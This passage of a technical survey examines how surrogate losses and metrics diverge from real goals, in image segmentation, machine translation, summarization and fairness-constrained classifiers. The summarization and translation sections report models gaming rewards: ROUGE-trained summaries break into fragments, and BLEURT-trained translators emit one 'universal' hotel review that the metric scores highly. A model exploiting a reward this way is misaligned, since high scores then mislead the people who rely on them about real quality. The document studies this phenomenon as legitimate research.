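Because soft Dice pushes predictions toward 0 and 1, its outputs also obscure which parts of an outline are doubtful. Yeung, Rundo and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating the Dice loss to handle neural network overconfidence*, measured this on six sets of medical images and proposed a modified loss called DSC++. The denominator of the Dice formula equals twice the overlap plus the false positives and false negatives. DSC++ raises each pixel's contribution to the false positives and false negatives to a power, which Yeung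 and colleagues set to 2. A pixel that is wrong by 0.5 then counts as only 0.25, while a completely wrong pixel still counts as 1, so the loss penalizes intermediate predictions less. In the lesion example, the best q falls from 1 to about 0.57, close to the true probability of 0.6.

They trained the same U-Net with each loss. Log loss is the average cross-entropy on the test images, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

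| Task | Log loss: cross-entropy | Log loss: soft Dice | Log loss: DSC++ | Dice score: cross-entropy | Dice score: soft Dice | Dice score: DSC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels | 0.051 | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| Breast tumours | 0.020 | 0.137 | 0.034 | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.842 |
| Cell nuclei | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Skin lesions | 0.083 | 0.373 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.882 |
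| Bowel polyps | 0.041 | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.894 |
| Kidney tumours | 0.031 | 0.124 | 0.045 | 0.188 | 0.232 | 0.429 |

DSC++ reduced the log loss of soft Dice by a factor of about three to five on every task, to roughly the level of cross-entropy. Yeung and colleagues chose an exponent of 2 using the retinal images, and it worked on the other five tasks without further tuning. The evidence for higher Dice scores is weaker. The breast tumour result comes from only 33 test images, and the reported error ranges cover differences between test images but not between training runs. Still, the Dice score did not drop noticeably on any task.

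Better probabilities also let users adjust a model after training. On the retinal images, moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 hardly changed the output of the network trained with soft Dice, because almost all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The network trained with DSC++ found 92 percent of the vessel pixels at a threshold of 0.2, and at a threshold of 0.8, 92 percent of the pixels it marked as vessel were correct. A doctor who would rather check a false alarm than miss a polyp could choose a low threshold.

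Whether a model scores higher by reflecting experts' disagreement depends on the metric. In one brain tumour task that Wang and colleagues used to test their semimetric loss, the experts disagreed so much that their outlines had an average Dice score of only 69 percent against the majority outline. Training on the plain average of the outlines instead of the majority vote lowered the model's Dice score against the majority outline from 58.6 to 52.4 percent, but raised the task's official score from 38.7 to 55.1 percent. The official score compares the prediction with the averaged outlines at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so a model scores higher if it shows where experts disagree.

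### Gains from the Lovász losses

The Lovász hinge is inconsistent for the Jaccard index, but it improved the index in controlled comparisons. Berman and colleagues took a network trained on Pascal VOC photographs and fine-tuned it to outline one kind of object at a time. Averaged over 20 kinds of object, the Jaccard index per image was 80.5 percent with the Lovász hinge, 77.1 percent with cross-entropy and 75.8 percent with the ordinary hinge loss. On new images, each loss was lowest when the network had been trained on it, so training on cross-entropy was not the best way to lower the Lovász hinge.

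They also used Lovász-Softmax to train the same type of network, DeepLab-v2, on all the classes together. They changed only the loss and, in some runs, the way they picked training images, cycling through the classes so that each one appeared regularly.

| Training on Pascal VOC | Jaccard index, cross-entropy | Jaccard index, Lovász-Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Cycling through classes | 75.5% | 76.5% |
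| Cycling, 50% more steps | 75.0% | 77.4% |

The Lovász-Softmax loss improves the score by 1.0 to 2.4 points. On the competition's separate test images, with some additional processing, the standard cross-entropy network scored 76.4 percent and the best Lovász-Softmax network scored 79.0 percent. However, cross-entropy reached 78.1 percent when training cycled through the classes, so more than half of the 2.6-point difference came from the choice of training images.

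On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, Berman and colleagues fine-tuned a small, fast network called ENet. Lovász-Softmax raised its Jaccard index from 58.3 to 63.1 percent, whereas more training with weighted cross-entropy hardly changed it. But a version of the index that gives small objects more weight fell from 34.4 to 34.1 percent, and from 64.0 to 61.1 percent when calculated for broader categories of object. The improvement was therefore specific to the metric that the loss approximates. Both networks are about a decade old, and the gains may differ with newer ones.

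### Choosing the region after training

Another approach keeps cross-entropy and changes the decision rule. *RankSEG* (Dai and Li, 2022) proved that cross-entropy followed by a fixed threshold of 0.5 is inconsistent for the expected Dice score. The probabilities are correct at the optimum, but the best threshold differs from image to image.

Whether marking a pixel as foreground raises the expected Dice score depends on the probabilities of other pixels as well as its own. Suppose an image has two pixels that might be foreground, independently of each other, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Marking only the first gives an expected Dice score of 0.52, and marking both raises it to 0.59. If the first pixel is instead certain to be foreground, marking only that pixel gives 0.87, and marking both lowers the score to 0.80.

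RankSEG therefore works in three steps:

1. Train a network with cross-entropy to estimate each pixel's probability.
2. Rank the pixels of a new image from the most to the least probable.
3. For each possible number of pixels, calculate the expected Dice score of marking that many from the top of the ranking, and keep the best.

Dai and Li proved that this procedure is consistent for the expected Dice score if the pixels' labels are independent given the image. A similar procedure works for the Jaccard index. They also proved that the loss in Dice score is at most a constant times the total error in the pixel probabilities. In terms of excess cross-entropy, the bound is proportional to the square root of the excess, like the bound for classification error, but also to the square root of the number of pixels. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, that second factor is 512, which makes the bound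 too loose to be of much use for a real network.

In experiments on Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and a set of polyp images, Dai and Li report significant improvements over fixed thresholds with several losses and network architectures. RankSEG needs no new training if a network already gives good probabilities. It uses them to choose the outline for the best Dice score, and their sum also gives an unbiased estimate of volume.

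The extra calculation at prediction time used to be an obstacle, especially when each pixel must belong to exactly one class. Dai and Li described this case as NP-hard in general and left it for later work. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) introduced an approximation for it whose running time grows linearly with the number of pixels.

RankSEG depends on accurate probabilities, which are hard to guarantee. Berman and colleagues tested a different algorithm with the same dependence, which Sebastian Nowozin had published in 2014 for the Jaccard index, on their best cross-entropy network. Over random batches of 21 images, the index fell from 68.7 to 65.1 percent, while their Lovász-Softmax network reached 72.5 percent. They attribute the drop to the cross-entropy network's inaccurate probabilities. Training directly on an overlap loss does not require accurate probabilities, since the outline can be good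 without them.

The independence assumption can also fail. In the lesion example, the uncertain region is either all lesion or all healthy. If it has a 0.45 probability of being lesion, leaving it out gives an expected Dice score of 0.85 and including it gives 0.82. A method that treats its many pixels as independent would include it, because 0.45 is above the cut-off of 0.41 that applies under independence.

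*On the Relaxation of Conditional Independence Assumption for Image Segmentation* (2026) drops the assumption and finds that the best region may not consist of the most probable pixels. For example, suppose a scan shows either a one-pixel spot, with probability 0.45, or one of two equally likely 10-pixel lesions that share one pixel. The shared pixel is more probable than the spot, at 0.55, but marking only the spot gives an expected Dice score of 0.45, while the best region built by adding pixels in order of probability gives 0.41. Finding the best region therefore requires knowing which pixels tend to occur together, and a network that outputs one probability per pixel does not provide that information.

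The decision rule also affects how to read comparisons between training losses. Bertels and colleagues calculated Dice scores by thresholding at 0.5. On ISLES 2017, this made the cross-entropy U-Net's predicted regions 23 ml too small on average, although the volume implied by its summed probabilities was only 2.9 ml too low. Part of soft Dice's lead there, 0.343 to 0.177, may therefore come from a poor threshold for cross-entropy. Applying RankSEG to the cross-entropy network would show how much, but they did not test this.

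## Experiments in translation and summarization

Soft Dice and the Lovász losses only approximate the metrics that people use to judge an outline. Translation and summarization systems can use reinforcement learning to train on the metric itself, which leaves little of the surrogate gap, the difference between the training loss and the metric. If the metric rises but people do not like the outputs any better, a likely reason is the metric gap, the difference between what the metric measures and what people want.

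### BLEU and human ratings at Google

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on cross-entropy and then refined them with reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a similar reward called GLEU. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the human translation, divides this count by the total number of sequences of those lengths in each text, and takes the smaller result. A small cross-entropy term kept training stable.

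Bilingual raters then scored English-to-French translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system in the table combines eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, cross-entropy only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

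Moving from the phrase-based system to the first neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At the same rate, the further 0.81 points of BLEU would have raised the rating by 0.14, but the rating fell slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that 500 sentences may have been too few, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. The sample was probably large enough to reveal a gain of 0.14, though not necessarily one of 0.05. If the ratings of two translations of the same sentence typically differ by 1 point, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.045.

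Reinforcement learning did not raise BLEU in every language either. For single models, the average score rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for German. Part of the French gain was also available without reinforcement learning. Adjusting the search for the best translation, so that it no longer favoured outputs that were short or skipped source words, raised BLEU on development data from 30.3 to 31.4 for a model trained on cross-entropy. The same adjustment raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2 for a model refined with reinforcement learning. Because the human ratings cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning improved real quality, Wu and colleagues left it out of their experiments on Google's production data.

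### Summaries trained on ROUGE

ROUGE metrics measure how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both summaries in the same order, with or without gaps. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model on news articles with cross-entropy, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or mixed with cross-entropy. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

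| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE scores but the worst summaries. Readability fell by 2.6 points, which is much clearer evidence of a gap between metric and quality than Google's flat ratings. One summary, of a report on a Formula 1 race, begins with two good sentences and then breaks up into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races." It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the cross-entropy model's summary. "Lewis", "Hamilton" and "has" all occur in the human summary, so the first fragment counts as three matches, and ROUGE does not penalize stopping before the verb is complete. When the reward was ROUGE-2, which counts shared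 word pairs, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

The mixed objective kept about 40 percent of the gain in ROUGE-L and got the highest human ratings. Cross-entropy makes a summary resemble ordinary text, a quality ROUGE does not measure. But the mixture did not make the summaries accurate. For the same race, it produced a readable summary that wrongly described one driver as another's team-mate.

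### Six metrics as training rewards

BLEU and ROUGE compare words, so a correct paraphrase can get a low score. Newer metrics use pretrained language models to compare meanings, and they agree better with human ratings. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested whether they also make better training rewards. They compared BLEU with five of these metrics:

- BERTScore matches the words of the two texts by their embeddings.
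- BARTScore is the log-probability that a language model called BART gives to one text when it has read the other.
- BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained to predict human ratings.

They trained a standard translation model with cross-entropy for each of six directions, English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model on each metric with minimum risk training, using 12 candidate translations per sentence, and kept the version with the highest score on that metric. The table shows the results for English to German. COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100 percent.

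| Reward | Change in the reward metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The lower BLEU after training on COMET or UniTE may be harmless, since a translation can keep the meaning in different words. After training on BLEURT, however, the model had mostly stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and staff and contains a misspelled word. For another 386, it produced a version that differs by one capital letter, bringing the total to 36 percent of the output.

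Yan and colleagues call this hotel text a universal translation, because BLEURT gives it a high score whatever the correct translation is. On BLEURT, where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, it scored 0.87 when the correct translation was "123", 0.90 when it was the letter "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. BARTScore has universal translations too. A German–English model trained to optimize it repeatedly produced long strings of "Mallorca!"

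For BLEURT, the damage depended on the direction of translation:

| Direction | Change in BLEURT | Change in BLEU | Training steps to the highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | 1,400 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | 250 |
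| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | 100 |

In translation into English, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE scores rose together, and BLEURT soon levelled off. In translation out of English, BLEURT kept rising while the translations got worse, so the version of the model with the highest BLEURT score was badly damaged. COMET and UniTE were still improving early in the English–German run. Training with BARTScore collapsed in every direction except Finnish to English.

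### Causes and remedies

Yan and colleagues suggest one cause for each of the two metrics, the first being repetition in the training data. The English–German collection contains many nearly identical hotel reviews, so the translation model produces such sentences easily. Minimum risk training compares only candidates that the model generates, so a faulty high score has no effect until one of them receives it. BLEURT was trained partly on the same kind of collection, supplemented with a large amount of synthetic text, which may be why it scores hotel reviews so highly. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation by retraining BLEURT on more balanced data.

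For BARTScore, they blame the metric's design. It equates quality with probability, and a language model can give a high probability to simple repeated words. When they scored outputs only by the probability of the reference translation given the output, the translation model learned endings that it could attach to a good translation without lowering the score.

They tested two remedies on the English–German model. The first mixed minimum risk training with cross-entropy, as Paulus and colleagues had done for summaries. With 40 or 60 percent of the weight on minimum risk training, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and scores on the learned metrics rose. The second combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, so that a sentence that one metric overrates still gets a low score from the other. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 percent.

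Both combinations also restored variety. The entropy of their output frequencies was 11.55 bits, which is the value when all 3,003 outputs differ. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, as if it had produced only about 96 different sentences, each equally often.

These tests compare metrics with other metrics, not with human ratings. COMET and UniTE build on the same pretrained model, as do BLEURT and BERTScore, and metrics that share a base model tend to agree. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a fault that all the metrics share.

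### Human judgements of learned rewards

Two earlier experiments used human judges, and learned rewards did better in them. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained models on either BLEURT or a smoothed version of BLEU. For each sentence, their loss raises the model's score for the best of ten candidate translations relative to the worst. Workers then compared the models' translations from German, Russian and Japanese into English with those of a model trained only on cross-entropy. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), coverage (whether anything is missing) and fluency. The table shows how often most of the workers found the new translation better or worse.

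| Reward | Adequacy, better / worse | Coverage, better / worse | Fluency, better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 24% / 22% | 23% / 17% | 21% / 21% |
| Smoothed BLEU | 26% / 16% | 22% / 16% | 21% / 17% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage, but their evidence is weak. Each result comes from at most 150 comparisons, so BLEURT's coverage result is about 35 wins against 26 losses, which could easily be chance. Smoothed BLEU did at least as well as BLEURT on adequacy when each was compared with the cross-entropy model, although BLEURT had a small lead when workers compared the two directly.

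The experiment shows that a large fall in BLEU need not mean a large fall in quality. For Japanese, training on BLEURT lowered BLEU from 28.8 to 20.8, yet workers found the new translation more adequate in 26 percent of cases and less adequate in 29 percent. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations on which the two metrics strongly disagreed, with BLEURT up and BLEU down, and judged 25 of them better than before and 5 worse. They also found a fault in BLEURT, whose score could change considerably when only a rare surname was changed. These results don't conflict with the hotel sentences, because all of Shu and colleagues' models translated into English, where Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT stable.

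*Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simpler reward, SIMILE, which averages the embeddings of the word pieces in each text, measures the angle between the two averages, and applies a penalty if the texts differ in length. Without the penalty, models learned to write long sentences that repeated words. The researchers combined this reward with cross-entropy and had translators rate 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5.

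| Into English from | Cross-entropy | BLEU reward | SIMILE reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

SIMILE had the highest average rating in three languages, but its lead over cross-entropy was statistically significant only for Russian. Its lead over the BLEU reward was significant for Russian and German. In Turkish, repetition was a serious problem despite the length penalty, and SIMILE's rating fell significantly. All the systems were weak, with ratings around 1, which means that only the topic is right. The results may not carry over to better systems.

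SIMILE also raised BLEU more than the BLEU reward did in all four languages. For German, BLEU was 27.5 with cross-entropy, 27.9 with the BLEU reward and 28.6 with SIMILE, so a different reward can be a better surrogate for a metric than the metric itself. Wieting and colleagues attribute this to SIMILE's finer distinctions between candidate translations. When they compared pairs of candidates for a German sentence, about 15 percent tied on BLEU and 1 percent on SIMILE, and ties give no training signal.

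### Whether the reward causes the gains

All these experiments rest on the assumption that training works by making high-scoring outputs more probable. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, arguing that reinforcement learning may help mainly by raising the probability of words that were already the most probable, an effect they call peakiness.

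Training on sampled outputs can make a model's favourite words more probable even if every output gets the same reward. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and every word earns a reward of 1. When training samples that word, the step raises its score by 0.1 units. When training samples another word, the step lowers the favourite's score by 0.9 units. The average change is zero, but nine steps out of ten make the favourite more probable. Training rarely samples words in the same context more than a few times, so in many contexts the large downward step never happens. In a simulation with 30,715 possible words and a constant reward, a single step was far more likely to raise the probability of the top words than to lower it.

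A second simulation gave the correct word a reward of 2, the model's ten most probable words 1 and all other words 0. After 100,000 steps, the correct word had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. When a real German–English system did not rank the correct word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time. Reinforcement learning raised that system's BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73, while its predictions became clearly more peaked.

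A constant reward improved BLEU about as much as a real one, which *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) describes as the most surprising result. The paper repeats the comparison with two models, one already trained on the same kind of text (transcribed talks) and one from a different domain.

| Further training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain |
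|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Cross-entropy on human translations | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward had almost no effect on BLEU, although in the new domain it made the predictions more peaked than any real reward did. A different version of *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* reports that the constant reward lowered the scores at first but gained 0.09 points with a smaller learning rate. In either version, more peaked predictions alone cannot explain a gain of up to 6.7 points.

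The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found gains of about half a point or less when the model had already learned from similar data, and when gains are that small, a constant reward can look as good as a real one. Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT* describes a 2018 study by Lijun Wu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning also barely improved well-tuned systems. The reward matters when the model has a lot left to learn. Even then, training directly on human translations did better, so rewards are most useful where no such translations exist. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured only BLEU, so their experiment supports the reward's effect on BLEU but doesn't test whether people would prefer the translations.

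Choshen and colleagues also proved that the usual form of minimum risk training can converge to a point that is not a local maximum of the expected reward. It still gave the highest BLEU score of any reward-based method in both of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's settings.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A metric can also influence the output without any further training. A translation system normally searches for its most probable translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead generates many candidates and chooses the one most similar to the others, with the metric as the measure of similarity. If u(y, y′) is the metric's score for translation y when y′ is the correct one, the system outputs the candidate with the highest value of

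(1/N) Σ u(y, y′)

where the sum runs over N candidates y′. The true translation is unknown, so the candidates stand in for it. With 100 candidates, comparing each with all the others takes 9,900 evaluations per sentence. Yan and colleagues therefore consider minimum risk training more efficient in use, since it needs the metric only during training.

Decoding inherits the metric's blind spots. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich used it in 2022 to study COMET, and found that COMET is insensitive to numbers and names. A small example shows how this leads to errors. Suppose a train leaves at 9:15 and the model generates three candidates:

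- A: "The train leaves at 9:50."
- B: "The train departs at 9:15."
- C: "The train will leave at 9:15."

Suppose a system picks the output with the highest average similarity to the other candidates, and that of three candidates, A gives the wrong time while B and C give the right one. A metric that ignores digits might give 0.90 for A and B, 0.92 for A and C, and 0.86 for B and C. The averages are then 0.91 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.89 for C, so the system picks A. If the metric subtracted 0.3 when two outputs gave different times, A would fall to 0.61 and the system would pick C, which would average 0.74.

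Decoding is less likely than training to collapse into hotel reviews, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A universal translation can be chosen only if the model happens to generate it for the source sentence. Training can make that translation more common with every step, until it dominates the output.

### Tuned systems at WMT 2025

Tuning to metrics has become a practical problem in the competition run by WMT, an annual machine translation conference. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the entries by automatic scores, but warn that the ranking may favour systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding or choose among candidate translations with a metric that needs no human translation. Some teams had also trained on the metrics behind the ranking. To limit the effect, the organizers combined three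 trained metrics with ratings from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, though some participants had used the same rating method as a training reward.

The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show how much the measures can disagree. Higher is better in every column.

| System | CometKiwi | MetricX | XCOMET | Rating by GPT-4.1 | Rating by Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
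| Yolu | 0.658 | −6.6 | 0.323 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | −7.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | −7.8 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 78.4 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth. Tuning to the trained metrics would produce this pattern, but so would language models favouring translations by other language models. GPT-4.1 was both a judge and a competitor. The automatic scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

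The choice of metric can also introduce bias. Researchers at WMT select metrics by how well they reproduce human judgements of competing systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that this procedure favours metrics that emphasize adequacy over fluency. Under the standard procedure, a large version of CometKiwi clearly beat a version of MetricX, but the order reversed when the test gave the two qualities more equal weight. A system tuned to the metric that wins under the standard procedure would also emphasize adequacy over fluency.

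The official WMT ranking uses human evaluation, which Kocmi and colleagues consider more reliable than automatic scoring. But 36 teams took part, and the budget covered only about 18 systems per language pair. The organizers chose these by automatic score, reserving eight places for smaller systems with openly available weights, and the systems left out received only an automatic ranking. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation.

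## Experiments with fairness constraints

The segmentation and translation experiments used a surrogate for the measure that training tries to improve. A surrogate can also replace a constraint, which is a limit that the finished model must satisfy. If the surrogate constraint is inaccurate, a model can satisfy it and still be far outside the actual limit, whereas an inaccurate surrogate objective usually reduces performance on the metric somewhat. Researchers have studied this problem in classifiers that must treat two groups of people equally.

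### Acceptance rates and average scores

Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of people in both groups. If a hiring model accepts 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants, the gap is 0.10. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) calls demographic parity the most widely used notion of fairness in the field, and counts a classifier as fair if the gap is below a limit that the user chooses. Parity may not be the right goal for every classifier. A bank might prefer equality of opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who would repay a loan.

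Acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, so the gap in acceptance rates between groups, like the error rate, has no usable gradient. The simplest relaxation replaces each decision with the raw score and requires the two groups to have the same average score. For a linear classifier, this constraint is convex. A popular version from 2017 limits the covariance between group membership and score. With membership coded as 0 or 1, the covariance is the difference in average scores multiplied by both groups' shares of the data, so the two versions are equivalent.

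Two groups can have the same average score but different acceptance rates. Suppose each group has ten applicants, and the model accepts anyone with a score above zero. In group A, eight applicants score 1 and two score −1. In group B, two score 7 and eight score −1. Both groups average 0.6, but the model accepts eight applicants from group A and only two from group B.

| Quantity averaged | Group A | Group B | Difference |
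|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (1 = accept, 0 = reject) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Raw score | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Sigmoid of the score | 0.639 | 0.415 | 0.224 |
| Sigmoid of 5 × the score | 0.796 | 0.205 | 0.591 |

The model satisfies the relaxed constraint exactly, yet it accepts 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, because two very high scores in group B offset the scores of the eight rejected members.

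*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) points out that the relaxed constraint also ignores the acceptance threshold. With the original scores, the acceptance rate is 0.6 higher for group A than for group B. Adding 2 to every score makes the model accept everyone, which removes the gap. Subtracting 2 makes it accept nobody from A and 20 percent of B, a gap of 0.2 in favour of B. The difference in average scores is zero in all three cases.

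*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes a variant that replaces the decision with the smaller of zero and the score. High scores then have no effect, but very low scores still do. The constraint is also no longer convex.

### Classifiers that satisfy the relaxed constraint

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) measured how unfair such classifiers are on six data sets, including CelebA (predicting from 38 descriptive labels whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph), Adult (predicting from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000) and a Dutch census. They trained a linear model and a more flexible one on each, with the permitted difference in average scores set to zero. The table shows results on test data, averaged over ten runs, with sex as the protected attribute.

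| Data and model | Score difference, unconstrained → constrained | True gap, unconstrained → constrained | True gap, SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.02 |
| CelebA, flexible | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.02 |

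On Adult, the constraint almost eliminated the difference in average scores for the flexible model but reduced the true gap by only one percentage point. The score difference stayed small on new data, so the relaxation, not overfitting, caused this failure. The cause is less clear on COMPAS, a data set about repeat offending, because the flexible model did not satisfy even the relaxed constraint on test data. Its true gap was 0.12, and its score difference on test data was 0.24.

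The relaxation worked well for the linear model on the Dutch data. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can equalize the average scores by changing a few people's scores a great deal, while leaving most decisions unchanged. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) proved in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* that some earlier fairness surrogates fail for non-convex models such as neural networks.

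A strict limit on the difference in average scores can also reject a fair model. It would have ruled out the fair SearchFair model on CelebA, which had a score difference of 0.42.

SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' own method, adds a convex surrogate for the gap to the training loss, with a weight λ, and then measures the true gap of the trained classifier. It raises λ if the model still favours the first group and lowers λ if the model now favours the second. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ. So if one value of λ gives a model that favours the first group and another gives a model that favours the second, some value in between gives a gap of zero. Ten rounds of halving the interval usually get close to that value. The surrogate can be inaccurate because it only has to push the model in the right direction.

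Achieving real fairness reduced accuracy more than meeting the relaxed constraint did. On CelebA, the linear model's error rate was 16 percent both without a constraint and with the relaxed one, but 19 percent with SearchFair. On a data set about crime in US communities, where the protected attribute was a community's racial make-up, the flexible model's error rate rose from 14 to 32 percent, close to the 34 percent error rate of a model that makes the same prediction for every community.

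In these comparisons, Lohaus and colleagues chose settings for accuracy alone, including the strength of regularization, which limits a model's complexity. When they instead chose the settings with the smallest measured gap among reasonably accurate models, the relaxed methods became about as fair as SearchFair on most data sets, though they still failed on CelebA with the linear model. Much of the improvement therefore came from measuring the true gap and using it to choose the settings.

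### Large scores and sigmoid surrogates

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) splits the true gap into the surrogate's value and an error term. The error term is the average of (decision − surrogate) in one group minus the same average in the other. In the example with ten applicants per group, the average with raw scores is 0.2 for group A and −0.4 for group B, so the error term is 0.6, which is the whole gap.

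When raw scores stand in for 0-or-1 decisions, one person can contribute an unlimited error. An applicant who scores 7 counts as 7 instead of 1, an error of 6. The sigmoid would turn that score into 0.999. Yao and colleagues found that more than 5 percent of people in Adult and COMPAS had outlying scores, compared with 0.82 percent in Bank Marketing, a data set about who will open a deposit account. The models accepted almost all of these people.

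They then trained linear classifiers with different surrogates as a penalty in the loss. The table shows the true gap on test data.

| Data | No penalty | Raw score | Sigmoid | Sigmoid with adjustable steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| COMPAS | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.030 |

Even the raw score removed most of the gap, which fits the Dutch result for simple models. The sigmoid did better on all three data sets, but only the improvement on Adult was clearly larger than the variation between runs. On Bank Marketing the standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.04. The adjustable sigmoid had an advantage because Yao and colleagues chose its steepness by measuring fairness on validation data. Accuracy on Adult fell from 83.8 percent without a penalty to 81.0 with the raw score and 80.5 with the adjustable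 sigmoid.

### When a small surrogate value is a guarantee

The hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, so a low average hinge loss guarantees a low training error. This argument fails for demographic parity, because the gap is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Overestimating both rates can make the estimated difference too small. A valid upper bound needs an overestimate of the first rate and an underestimate of the rate subtracted from it. Bounding the gap in the opposite direction requires an underestimate of the first rate and an overestimate of the second.

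Yongkai Wu and colleagues built such a constraint in 2019 from convex and concave bounds, but the bounds are very loose. On a small artificial data set, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy the constraints unless the permitted gap was above 1.13 in both directions. The true gap can never exceed 1, so satisfying the constraints guaranteed nothing about it.

A sigmoid gives a useful guarantee if it is close to the actual decisions. Suppose its value is within γ of 0 for everyone the model rejects and within γ of 1 for everyone it accepts. Each group's average is then within γ of its acceptance rate. If the surrogate gap is at most ε, it follows that

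true gap ≤ ε + 2γ

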